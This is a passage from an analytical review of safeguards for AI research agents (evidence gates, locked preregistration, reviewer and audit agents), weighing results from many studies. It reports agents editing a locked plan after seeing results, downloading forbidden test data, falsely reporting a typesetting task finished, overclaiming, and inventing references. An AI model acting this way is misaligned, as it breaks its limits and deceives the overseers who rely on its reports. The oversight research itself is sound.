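SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, provides a better outcome measure because its official tests score the code by running it, regardless of what the agent writes about it. An ordinary coding agent passed 7 of 50 steps, and the same agent with ResearchLoop passed 24. The gate for this result also excluded tests written by the agent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the steps are independent (p = 0.0004), but the 50 steps come from only 15 problems, and each condition ran once.

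It is less clear that the gates caused the improvement. In an earlier test on 30 competition mathematics problems, a version of ResearchLoop made the model plan, solve, verify and audit before answering, and correct answers rose from 1 to 20. Checking for missing files cannot produce a mathematical answer, so most of that gain presumably came from working in stages, and the same may be true of the gain on SciCode.

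### Complete records and true claims

Other evidence gates have the same measurement problem. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tests two gates. The first approves a list of required outputs before a run, and the second checks a logging service for them afterwards. On eight tasks, false claims of success fell from eight with prompts alone to two with only the second gate and none with both. But Chen counted a claim as true only if the log contained the required evidence, and logging was optional in the prompt-only system. The eight false claims in that system therefore show only that records were missing, and the agent may still have done the work.

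Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, separate the two problems. Their system, XCIENTIST, requires specified files and comparisons before work can move to the next stage. They audited XCIENTIST and three other systems, checking whether each system's claims matched the cited sources, the code and the experiments. The totals below are sums of their published counts, which can include more than one check of the same claim.

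| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Too little evidence to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (59%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (42%) |

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had nearly the same rate of confirmed mismatches, but they differed greatly in how many claims an auditor could check. The claims that could not be checked may include more mismatches, so better records are valuable, but they are not evidence that the claims are more accurate.

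### Gates that test the result

A gate can also test the statistics behind a claim. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built such a system for brain-imaging studies. A language model writes an analysis plan that names the effect, its expected direction, the datasets and the variables to adjust for. The software locks the plan with a hash before it reads any outcome data, and fixed code runs the analysis. At the strictest setting, a claim must pass five gates:

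- The effect is still significant after correction for every test the agent tried.
- No measured difference between scanners, sites or software versions could explain it.
- The sample is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree.
- The effect appears again, in the same direction, in separate data.

The first gate addresses post-hoc selection. For claims about a single measurement, it divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the largest of three counts: the tests the plan declared, the tests in the agent's history, and the tests the code ran. If an agent declares one test but its history contains twenty, the threshold falls to 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. This works only if the history is complete. Ding and colleagues note that nothing in a typical research system records the comparisons an agent discards. CONFIRM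 withholds a claim if its search history is unknown.

Wei and colleagues tested the gates on 150 claims with deliberate flaws. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of them, while two kinds of AI judge and two simple statistical rules accepted 23% to 38%. These alternatives did worst on claims that compared groups scanned mostly at different sites. They accepted 79% to 100% of these, although the AI judges had received figures that showed the problem.

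A nearly perfect score is unsurprising, since the flaws were violations of the rules that the gates enforce. On 70 claims from the published literature that experts had labelled, the strictest setting and an AI judge each accepted 41% of the supported claims. CONFIRM accepted two of the 19 unsupported claims (11%) and the judge accepted four (21%), a difference of only two claims. Stronger evidence comes from a separate set of analyses, in which 63% of the claims that CONFIRM confirmed replicated on held-out data, compared with 15% of those it withheld.

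Failing a gate can also help the agent repair a design. CONFIRM withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the version of the image-processing software varied with age and the plan had not adjusted for it. The agent added that adjustment to the plan, and the revised claim passed, including on held-out data. Each retry counts as another test, which makes it harder to pass by trying repeatedly. Wei and colleagues had an agent try 10,716 revisions of the deliberately flawed claims, and none passed.

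### Human decisions and fixed code

Some judgments are hard to turn into code, such as whether a comparison can establish cause and effect. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a person approve the research question, the strategy for identifying a causal effect, and finally publication. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates. Fixed programs prepared the data and ran the regressions, so the model did not write that code.

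In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 200 studies on four health and population datasets, half with this arrangement and half without either safeguard. Both halves used identical prompts for the reasoning steps they shared. Critical failures fell from 72% without the safeguards to 16% with them. Another 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the effects of the two safeguards, with 20 runs in each cell.

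| Share of runs that failed | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data-processing code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

On average, the human gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, and the fixed code lowered it by 30. A simple comparison of proportions gives p-values of about 0.07 and 0.007, so the evidence for the fixed code is stronger.

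The safeguards appear to overlap in Zhu and colleagues' results, since the human gates prevented 25 points of failure when the model wrote the code but only 15 when the code was fixed. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the safeguards reinforce each other, because removing both added 50 points of failure, more than the combined effect of removing each one separately (15 and 25 points). With 20 runs per cell, the pattern could also be due to chance.

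The definition of failure favours the runs with gates. If the person withheld a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, but the runs without gates had no way to withhold anything. In one run, the agent studied whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation. The groups had been diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. Early drafts played this down, and the person refused publication at the last gate. This prevented a false claim, but the agent had still designed a bad study.

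The reviewers' separate ratings allow a fairer comparison of the designs. They found the causal strategy not credible in 69% of the runs without safeguards and 35% of the runs with them. Of the 100 runs with safeguards, 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 others had a weak causal strategy but did not count as failures, presumably because the person had withheld them. The safeguards thus roughly halved the share of weak designs and kept many of the remaining ones from becoming published claims. The reviewers were not told which arrangement had produced a study, but a record that ended with a gate decision would have revealed it.

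It is also unclear how the fixed code helped. Data-processing errors were the main fault in only one failed run in each arm of the main experiment, though some may have gone uncounted because only one main fault was recorded per failed run. Fabrication, including invented references, fell from 21 runs to 3, and conclusions that contradicted the results fell from 18 to 3. Perhaps a model invents less when it receives the output of a working program.

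### Plans locked in advance

A gate at the end of a project can detect that the agent changed its plan after seeing the results only if it has an unaltered copy of the plan. Preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, supplies that copy. In Lee and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 apparently edited its dated plan to match what it had run. A hash of the original plan, stored where the agent could not reach it, would have exposed the edit.

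In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested how fictional biographies in a prompt affect the code a model writes. An earlier attempt had run six models instead of the planned two, with the preregistration unsigned. In response, they added a lock that kept the main run from starting until checks confirmed a signature at least 24 hours old, matching file hashes and the exact list of models. A request in the chat to add a model counted only as a proposed amendment.

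The project's log shows that the agent repeatedly refused to start while the plan was unsigned, and stopped again when a setting did not match the signed version. Readers cannot verify the signature from the released files. The checks also missed a prompt that revealed notes about the hidden tests for one of the 12 tasks.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, used AI agents as assistants in a study of a small model that plays a shooting game. They hashed each plan before opening its random seeds, tried every analysis script on cases with known answers, and had software compare every reported number with the logs. They credit their checks with catching two errors:

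- A pilot figure for how often the model agreed with its teacher included decisions made after the ammunition had run out, which could not affect accuracy.
- An agent that was asked to typeset the paper cut it from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished.

Counts of words, pages and citations exposed the second error; preregistration did not catch it. Shin and colleagues provide a clearer example of what a locked plan can do. They planned to replay recorded games under controlled timing, and committed in advance not to treat the replays as equivalent to live play unless at least 90% matched. None of the 150 replays matched, so they did not use the results as evidence about live play.

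These are single cases chosen by the people who designed the checks, and neither project ran a comparison without the checks. They show that such locks are workable, but not how often the locks prevent errors.

Locks can also be incomplete. The experiment in *SlowLab* (2026) could start only if all 167 locked files were unchanged, but the lock did not cover the preregistration documents, which the project published before the run and recorded hashes for afterwards. A lock also doesn't help if researchers have already tried many analyses and register the one that worked. For studies that use a language model to analyse data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to the procedure, then running it on the next eligible model released. This reduced the problem, but four of six later models still allowed at least one manipulated result.

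An agent can also drift from a locked plan while carrying it out. *FARS* (2026) describes a harness that gives the agent one item of the plan at a time, because an agent that both runs the experiments and reports on them could change the success criteria without anyone noticing.

### Cost and paperwork

The protocols seem to add little computing or setup time. Chen measured about 8% computing overhead on the eight tasks, and Xia and Wang needed less than five minutes to write each task contract. Zhu and colleagues' studies cost $0.80 to $1.50 each in model calls, but they did not measure the person's time. Three gates in each of 100 studies can require up to 300 decisions, and a person facing that many may start approving requests without reading them closely. *LoopTitan* (2026) describes a project that limited how often people had to give approval. They approved each study's specification,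 but a batch of runs needed further approval only if it would exceed the computing budget.

Strict gates may also block some true findings. CONFIRM's strictest setting withheld 59% of the claims that the literature supports. Of these withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset, perhaps because the original finding was wrong or because the dataset was too small to detect the effect. Wei and colleagues offer a more lenient setting for exploratory work, and Xia and Wang also allow lighter gates for claims not yet meant for a paper.

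Xia and Wang warn that gates can turn into paperwork if they reward the amount of documentation over critical thinking. The final package of their own project passed all 159 checks, on matters such as checksums, file formats and the anonymity of the PDF, but no check addressed whether citing a file is a good definition of support. One can test whether a gate does more than count files by submitting claims with complete records and a known flaw, as Wei and colleagues did, and seeing how many get through.

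## Reviewer and audit agents

Software can check that a results file exists or that a plan is unchanged, but it cannot easily judge whether a comparison was fair. Many systems leave that judgment to a reviewer agent. An audit agent does similar work but has the full record of the run, so it can trace a claim back to the code and logs.

A reviewer can raise the score other reviewers give a paper, find errors, or reduce the number of errors in the finished work, and any one of these can happen without the others. Suppose a draft has ten errors and the reviewer finds six. If the agent corrects two of them and only softens its wording about the other four, the score may rise a lot even though eight errors remain. Most studies measure scores or errors found, because counting the remaining errors requires examining the final version as well.

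### Higher scores from other reviewers

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built peer review into a system that tries to improve on the method of a published machine learning paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores each draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, one agent plans extra experiments to answer the criticism, another runs them, a third revises the paper, and ScholarPeer scores it again. By contrast, Fei and colleagues' agents only had to append a review to their reports.

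Nam and colleagues also scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system did not use for revision.

| Rounds of review | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 49 (46.9%) | 24 of 49 (49.0%) |
| One | 39 of 49 (79.6%) | 36 of 49 (73.5%) |
| Two | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |

The first round helped with both reviewers. The Stanford reviewer's average score rose only from 5.6 to 5.8, so there had probably been many drafts just below its acceptance threshold. The second round gained seven more acceptances from ScholarPeer and lost two from the Stanford reviewer. That loss could be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved anything except the score the system was trying to raise.

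Even a score from an unfamiliar reviewer is only an indirect measure of quality. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on The AI Scientist, found that the system's automated reviewer predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. The automated reviewer therefore predicts acceptance about as well as people do, but human reviewers sometimes accept papers with serious errors, as they did with the contaminated workshop paper from The AI Scientist v2.

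Self-review can raise scores too, but the gains are hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues' agents reviewed and revised their own ideas and experiments, two of the three agents raised their own scores by two to three points on average. Some of this increase would have happened without any revision, because the agents revised only work that had scored below a threshold, and unusually low scores tend to rise when the work is scored again. Revising the finished paper did little. Claude Code's scores rose in 43% of rounds and fell in 23%, with an average change of zero.

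In addition to using review scores, Nam and colleagues ran an integrity audit that checked whether the code reproduces the reported scores, whether the solution breaks the task's rules, whether the references exist, and whether the paper's description of the method matches the code. They ran the audit with and without agents that repair such problems.

| Check | Without repair agents | With repair agents |
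|---|---|---|
| Scores reproduced | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |
| Task rules broken | 1 of 50 papers | 0 of 49 papers |
| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Method matches code | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 papers |

This is direct evidence of fewer errors in the final papers, though only errors of a limited kind. The repair agents searched for the same problems that the audit then counted, and they fixed mismatches between paper and code by rewriting the paper, which made the description accurate but left the experiment unchanged. An untuned baseline would pass all four checks if the paper described it accurately. The system also picks its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, and none of the checks measures how much that selection inflates the reported gain.

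### Finding misreported results

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose records are designed to be easy to audit. The system saves every request to its sub-agents, the resulting report, and the version of the code at that point. An audit agent in read-only form can search these records.

To test the audits, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying variable stars and corrupted 25 of them to make the results look better. They inflated effects, deleted limitations or described validation that never happened. They did the same for two other systems, Kosmos and a coding agent running in a loop, and repeated the test with five different selections of claims. Auditors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models then labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

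The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved an F1 score of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's claims. F1 combines the share of corrupted claims the auditor flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. Its score fell to 0.268 when it had only the report. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.667, so the low score means it flagged very few. Unless most of those flags were wrong, it found fewer than one in five corrupted claims.

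The high score partly depends on half the claims being false. If the auditor flags 96.5% of the false claims and 96.5% of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 3.5% of the sound claims. With the same error rates, about four in ten flags would be wrong in a report where one claim in 20 is false.

Auditors did worse with the records of the other two systems, especially those auditors based on the lower-tier models Terra and Luna. One corrupted claim concerned a design error. The coding agent had warned in its report that it used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it, and the corruption removed this warning. All three auditors missed the change. The evidence was in the files but scattered across separate experiments.

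A corrupted claim contradicts the record, so an auditor can find it by comparing the two. But many design errors create no contradiction. For example, if an agent tunes on test data and accurately reports the score, the report matches the record. Queen and colleagues therefore say the test measures how well auditors find errors in research records, not scientific correctness.

Audit agents helped experts find some design errors in DiscoveryAgent's work. In a genetics project, an audit revealed that the system had treated genes as related because their names started with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion. The system had also reported that a group of genes contained unusually many potential drug targets. When an audit agent repeated the analysis and accounted for how thoroughly each gene had been annotated, only one of the associations held up.

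### People with and without an audit agent

Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine learning researchers one hour each to look for errors in an agent-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four received the paper and code and could not use AI tools. The other four also received the full records and an audit agent.

The group with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors per person, compared with 0.25 in the other group. The reported 14-fold improvement is relative to a very small baseline, since the four people without the agent found only one error between them. With groups this small, the p-value would be about 0.03 even if everyone with the agent had found more errors than anyone without it. People with the agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors, but Queen and colleagues had deliberately removed the easy ones.

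The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI help from that of better records, because one group had both. A third group with an ordinary AI assistant and only the paper and code would have separated the two. In the audit group, 19 of 33 findings matched no planted error, and it is unclear how to interpret them because some may be real faults in the agent's original work.

### Checking the experiment behind a claim

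In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer that looks for design faults as well as misreporting. FactReview splits a paper into claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations, the code and the experiments. For experimental design, it checks whether each conclusion has an experiment behind it, whether the comparisons are fair, and whether ablations isolate the important components. It then marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

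The system's verdicts were compared with human labels for 300 papers, 52 of them written by AI. The table shows how often several versions of the system approved sound claims, and how often they approved claims that the annotators considered flawed or questionable.

| Version | Faulty claims approved | Sound claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| Without the experimental-design check | 12.7% | 80.2% |
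| All checks, but one is enough for approval | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| A language model applies the decision rules | 12.4% | 80.9% |

The design check prevented about 180 wrong approvals among the 3,050 faulty claims and about 105 correct approvals among the 4,033 sound ones. Removing any check makes approval easier, because a claim normally needs support from two thirds of the checks that apply to it, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. The version that kept every check but required support from only one approved more sound claims and fewer faulty ones than the version without the design check. The design check therefore supplies information that the other checks lack.

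The last row of the table concerns written rules. Normally a language model judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and software turns those judgments into a verdict. When Yue and colleagues instead gave a language model the same evidence and the complete rules and let it reach the verdict itself, it approved nearly twice as many faulty claims. A reviewer agent, like a research agent, can disregard a rule in its prompt, and having software apply the rule fixes this for both.

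Adding more checks to the list helped less. On the 60 papers with complete labels, an expanded list raised the share of faulty claims that FactReview identified from 77.0% to 78.3%, but also raised the share of faulty claims that it approved from 7.2% to 7.8%. Both versions had the same time and token budget, so the extra checks presumably left less time and fewer tokens for the others.

FactReview can also run a paper's code, which in one case exposed a missing control. A paper claimed its system generates city scenes according to a text instruction. FactReview ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures. Only eight of the 28 papers with code yielded usable evidence. The rest did not, mostly because files were missing or the software would not install or run.

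Yue and colleagues also measured how much FactReview helps human reviewers, and compared it with an ordinary AI assistant, Codex. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. They found 5.6 known problems per paper when working alone, 7.1 with Codex's reports and 9.4 with FactReview's. The gain with Codex was therefore about 40% of the gain with FactReview. FactReview may have had an advantage, because its own software proposed the claims that annotators corrected and labelled for the answer key. The students took 96 minutes per paper when working alone and 25 minutes with FactReview, including time spent checking its evidence.

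### What remains after revision

Finding an error improves the research only if someone then corrects it. In one well-documented case, DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations when it downloaded the held-out test data, despite an instruction not to. An audit agent noticed that DiscoveryAgent was using stored predictions and traced them to the download. Revising the paper alone could not have removed the leaked information from the model. Because the system had saved its earlier states, Queen and colleagues were able to restore the project to its state after the fifth round. They then blocked the web addresses and reran the later rounds. Further audits found no more access to the test data.

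*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five runs in which Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question, did the research and wrote a draft. In each run, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis from the research agent's records, checked that the plans predated the results, and wrote a review. The research agent had two hours to respond and revise.

The reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five drafts, and its main criticisms concerned their interpretation. The agents adopted 29 of its 40 findings fully and the other 11 partly. Fei and colleagues' agents, which were not instructed to revise, usually did not fix the flaws they had identified.

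The most serious finding concerned a study of wetlands. The agent asked whether satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model produces to summarise satellite images, help to match wetlands with similar flooding patterns. It already had data on terrain, surface water and drainage, so it had to show that the embeddings added something to that data. Extra variables can change the matches by chance, so the agent planned controls with shuffled embeddings and other random seeds. It also wrote a rule, before seeing any results, for when to qualify its claim.

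The controls changed the matches as much as the real embeddings did. If real embeddings improve a score by three points and shuffled ones also improve it by three, the gain can't be attributed to the information in the embeddings. The agent still presented the improvement in the draft's abstract, against its own rule. After the review, it restated the main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

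This agent had designed a good experiment and written a suitable rule in advance, yet it still overclaimed. The preregistered plan could not prevent this by itself, because someone or something had to compare the abstract with it. In another run, the abstract began with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. The agent restored those conditions after the review.

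Fujimura did not have the final versions reviewed again with their records, so we know that the agents responded to every finding but not how many problems their responses solved or introduced. The study also had no runs without a reviewer for comparison. Two other AI models reviewed the finished papers, but without the code or data. Nineteen of their 20 reviews described the main result as partly predictable from how the agent had set up the study, a problem that is hard to fix in two hours at the end of a project.

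Criticism before the experiments can prevent such problems with less work. In each of Fujimura's runs, another model commented on the proposed questions, and each time the comments changed what the agent compared or measured. One agent had planned to calibrate and validate its estimates of crop diversity with the same map, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the criticism, it switched to farmers' declarations. The later reviewer pointed out that the same database of declarations supplied both the true values and the labels for checking them, so a version of the original problem remained.

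### Shared blind spots

An author agent and a reviewer agent built on similar models may make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues note that reviewer agents usually come from the same model family as the agents they review. If a model doesn't recognise that shuffling pairs of recordings can leak test data, a second copy may not either.

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, both will miss 0.09 + 0.44 × 0.21, or about 18%. Correlations of this size may be realistic. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. With equally correlated judges, the effective number of votes is

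*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For nine judges to count as two, ρ has to be about 0.44. Choosing a reviewer from another developer may therefore give less independence than it seems to.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about using agents to research whether more advanced AI systems are safe. It argues that training on human feedback makes the remaining errors harder to find, because it rewards work that looks correct to reviewers and so removes only the errors they notice.

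Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 45 and miss 55. If training reduces the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, reviewers catch 13 and miss 47. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 45% to 22%. Anyone who judged the agent by the number of errors caught would greatly overestimate its improvement.

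Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not check for it.

This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it is strongest for the research it was written about, because developers cannot safely find out whether an advanced AI system is dangerous by releasing it. In ordinary machine learning, a fresh test set can expose an error that every reviewer missed. In ScientistTwo's second round of review, only the reviewer that guided the revisions accepted more papers, which fits the argument. But that system revised papers to satisfy a reviewer and did not train a model to do so, and the evidence comes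 from only a few papers.

### Access, ability and independence

An independent reviewer does little good if it can't see the evidence. Queen and colleagues used auditors from a different developer than the Claude models that did the research and corrupted the claims, but the auditors found few of the corruptions without the research records. In Luo and colleagues' study, which kept the auditor model the same, access to logs and code raised its accuracy from 51% to 74%.

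A reviewer's procedure can matter more than the model it uses. Yue and colleagues compared FactReview with a single model call on 60 papers, running each method with two different models.

| Model | Faulty claims approved, single call | Faulty claims approved, FactReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 26.8% | 8.5% |

The procedure made a difference of 18 to 23 percentage points, and the choice of model one to three. Both models were strong, however, and a weak one might not follow the procedure as well. In Queen and colleagues' test, the lower-tier auditors fell further behind when the records were less organised, so ability probably matters most when the evidence is hard to find.

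Results for AI-written papers give mixed support to the idea of shared blind spots. Shared blind spots would explain why FactReview approved 8.4% of the faulty claims in those papers, compared with 4.4% in papers accepted at ICLR. But it approved 9.5% in papers from *Nature Communications*, and it correctly identified a larger share of the faulty claims in AI-written papers (79.9%) than in the accepted ICLR papers (69.3%). These rates may differ simply because the groups contain different kinds of claims and errors.

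There is also little sign that agents favour their own papers. Zhang and colleagues had each of their three agents score all 117 papers. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by an average of 2.8 points, mostly because some agents were harsher overall. Each agent's papers, including Codex's own, received their lowest scores from Codex and their highest from Kimi Code. An agent that doesn't favour its own papers could still overlook errors that it would have made itself.

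In *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents, the reviewers came from the same model family as the agents. In discussing its limitations, the paper explains that a constant bias towards the reviewers' own model family cancels out when the same reviewers judge two conditions, although it can still inflate the absolute scores.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared model family. Doing so would require authors and reviewers from each of at least two model families, with the same access to the records and the same budget. Human experts would have to establish which errors the papers contain, preferably errors the agents made naturally. If each family's reviewers missed more errors in their own family's papers than the other family's reviewers did, it would show that shared blind spots matter.

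Until then, using reviewers from two developers and giving both reviewers full access to the records is a reasonable precaution. It would be cheap compared with the research. FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and its total cost averaged $14.40 for papers where it completed an experiment. Nam and colleagues spent about $3,765 to produce one paper.

People still have to decide which criticisms are right. In one of Queen and colleagues' sessions, the audit agent reported a numerical error in the paper. When the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict this, the agent found that it had confused two different quantities and withdrew the criticism.
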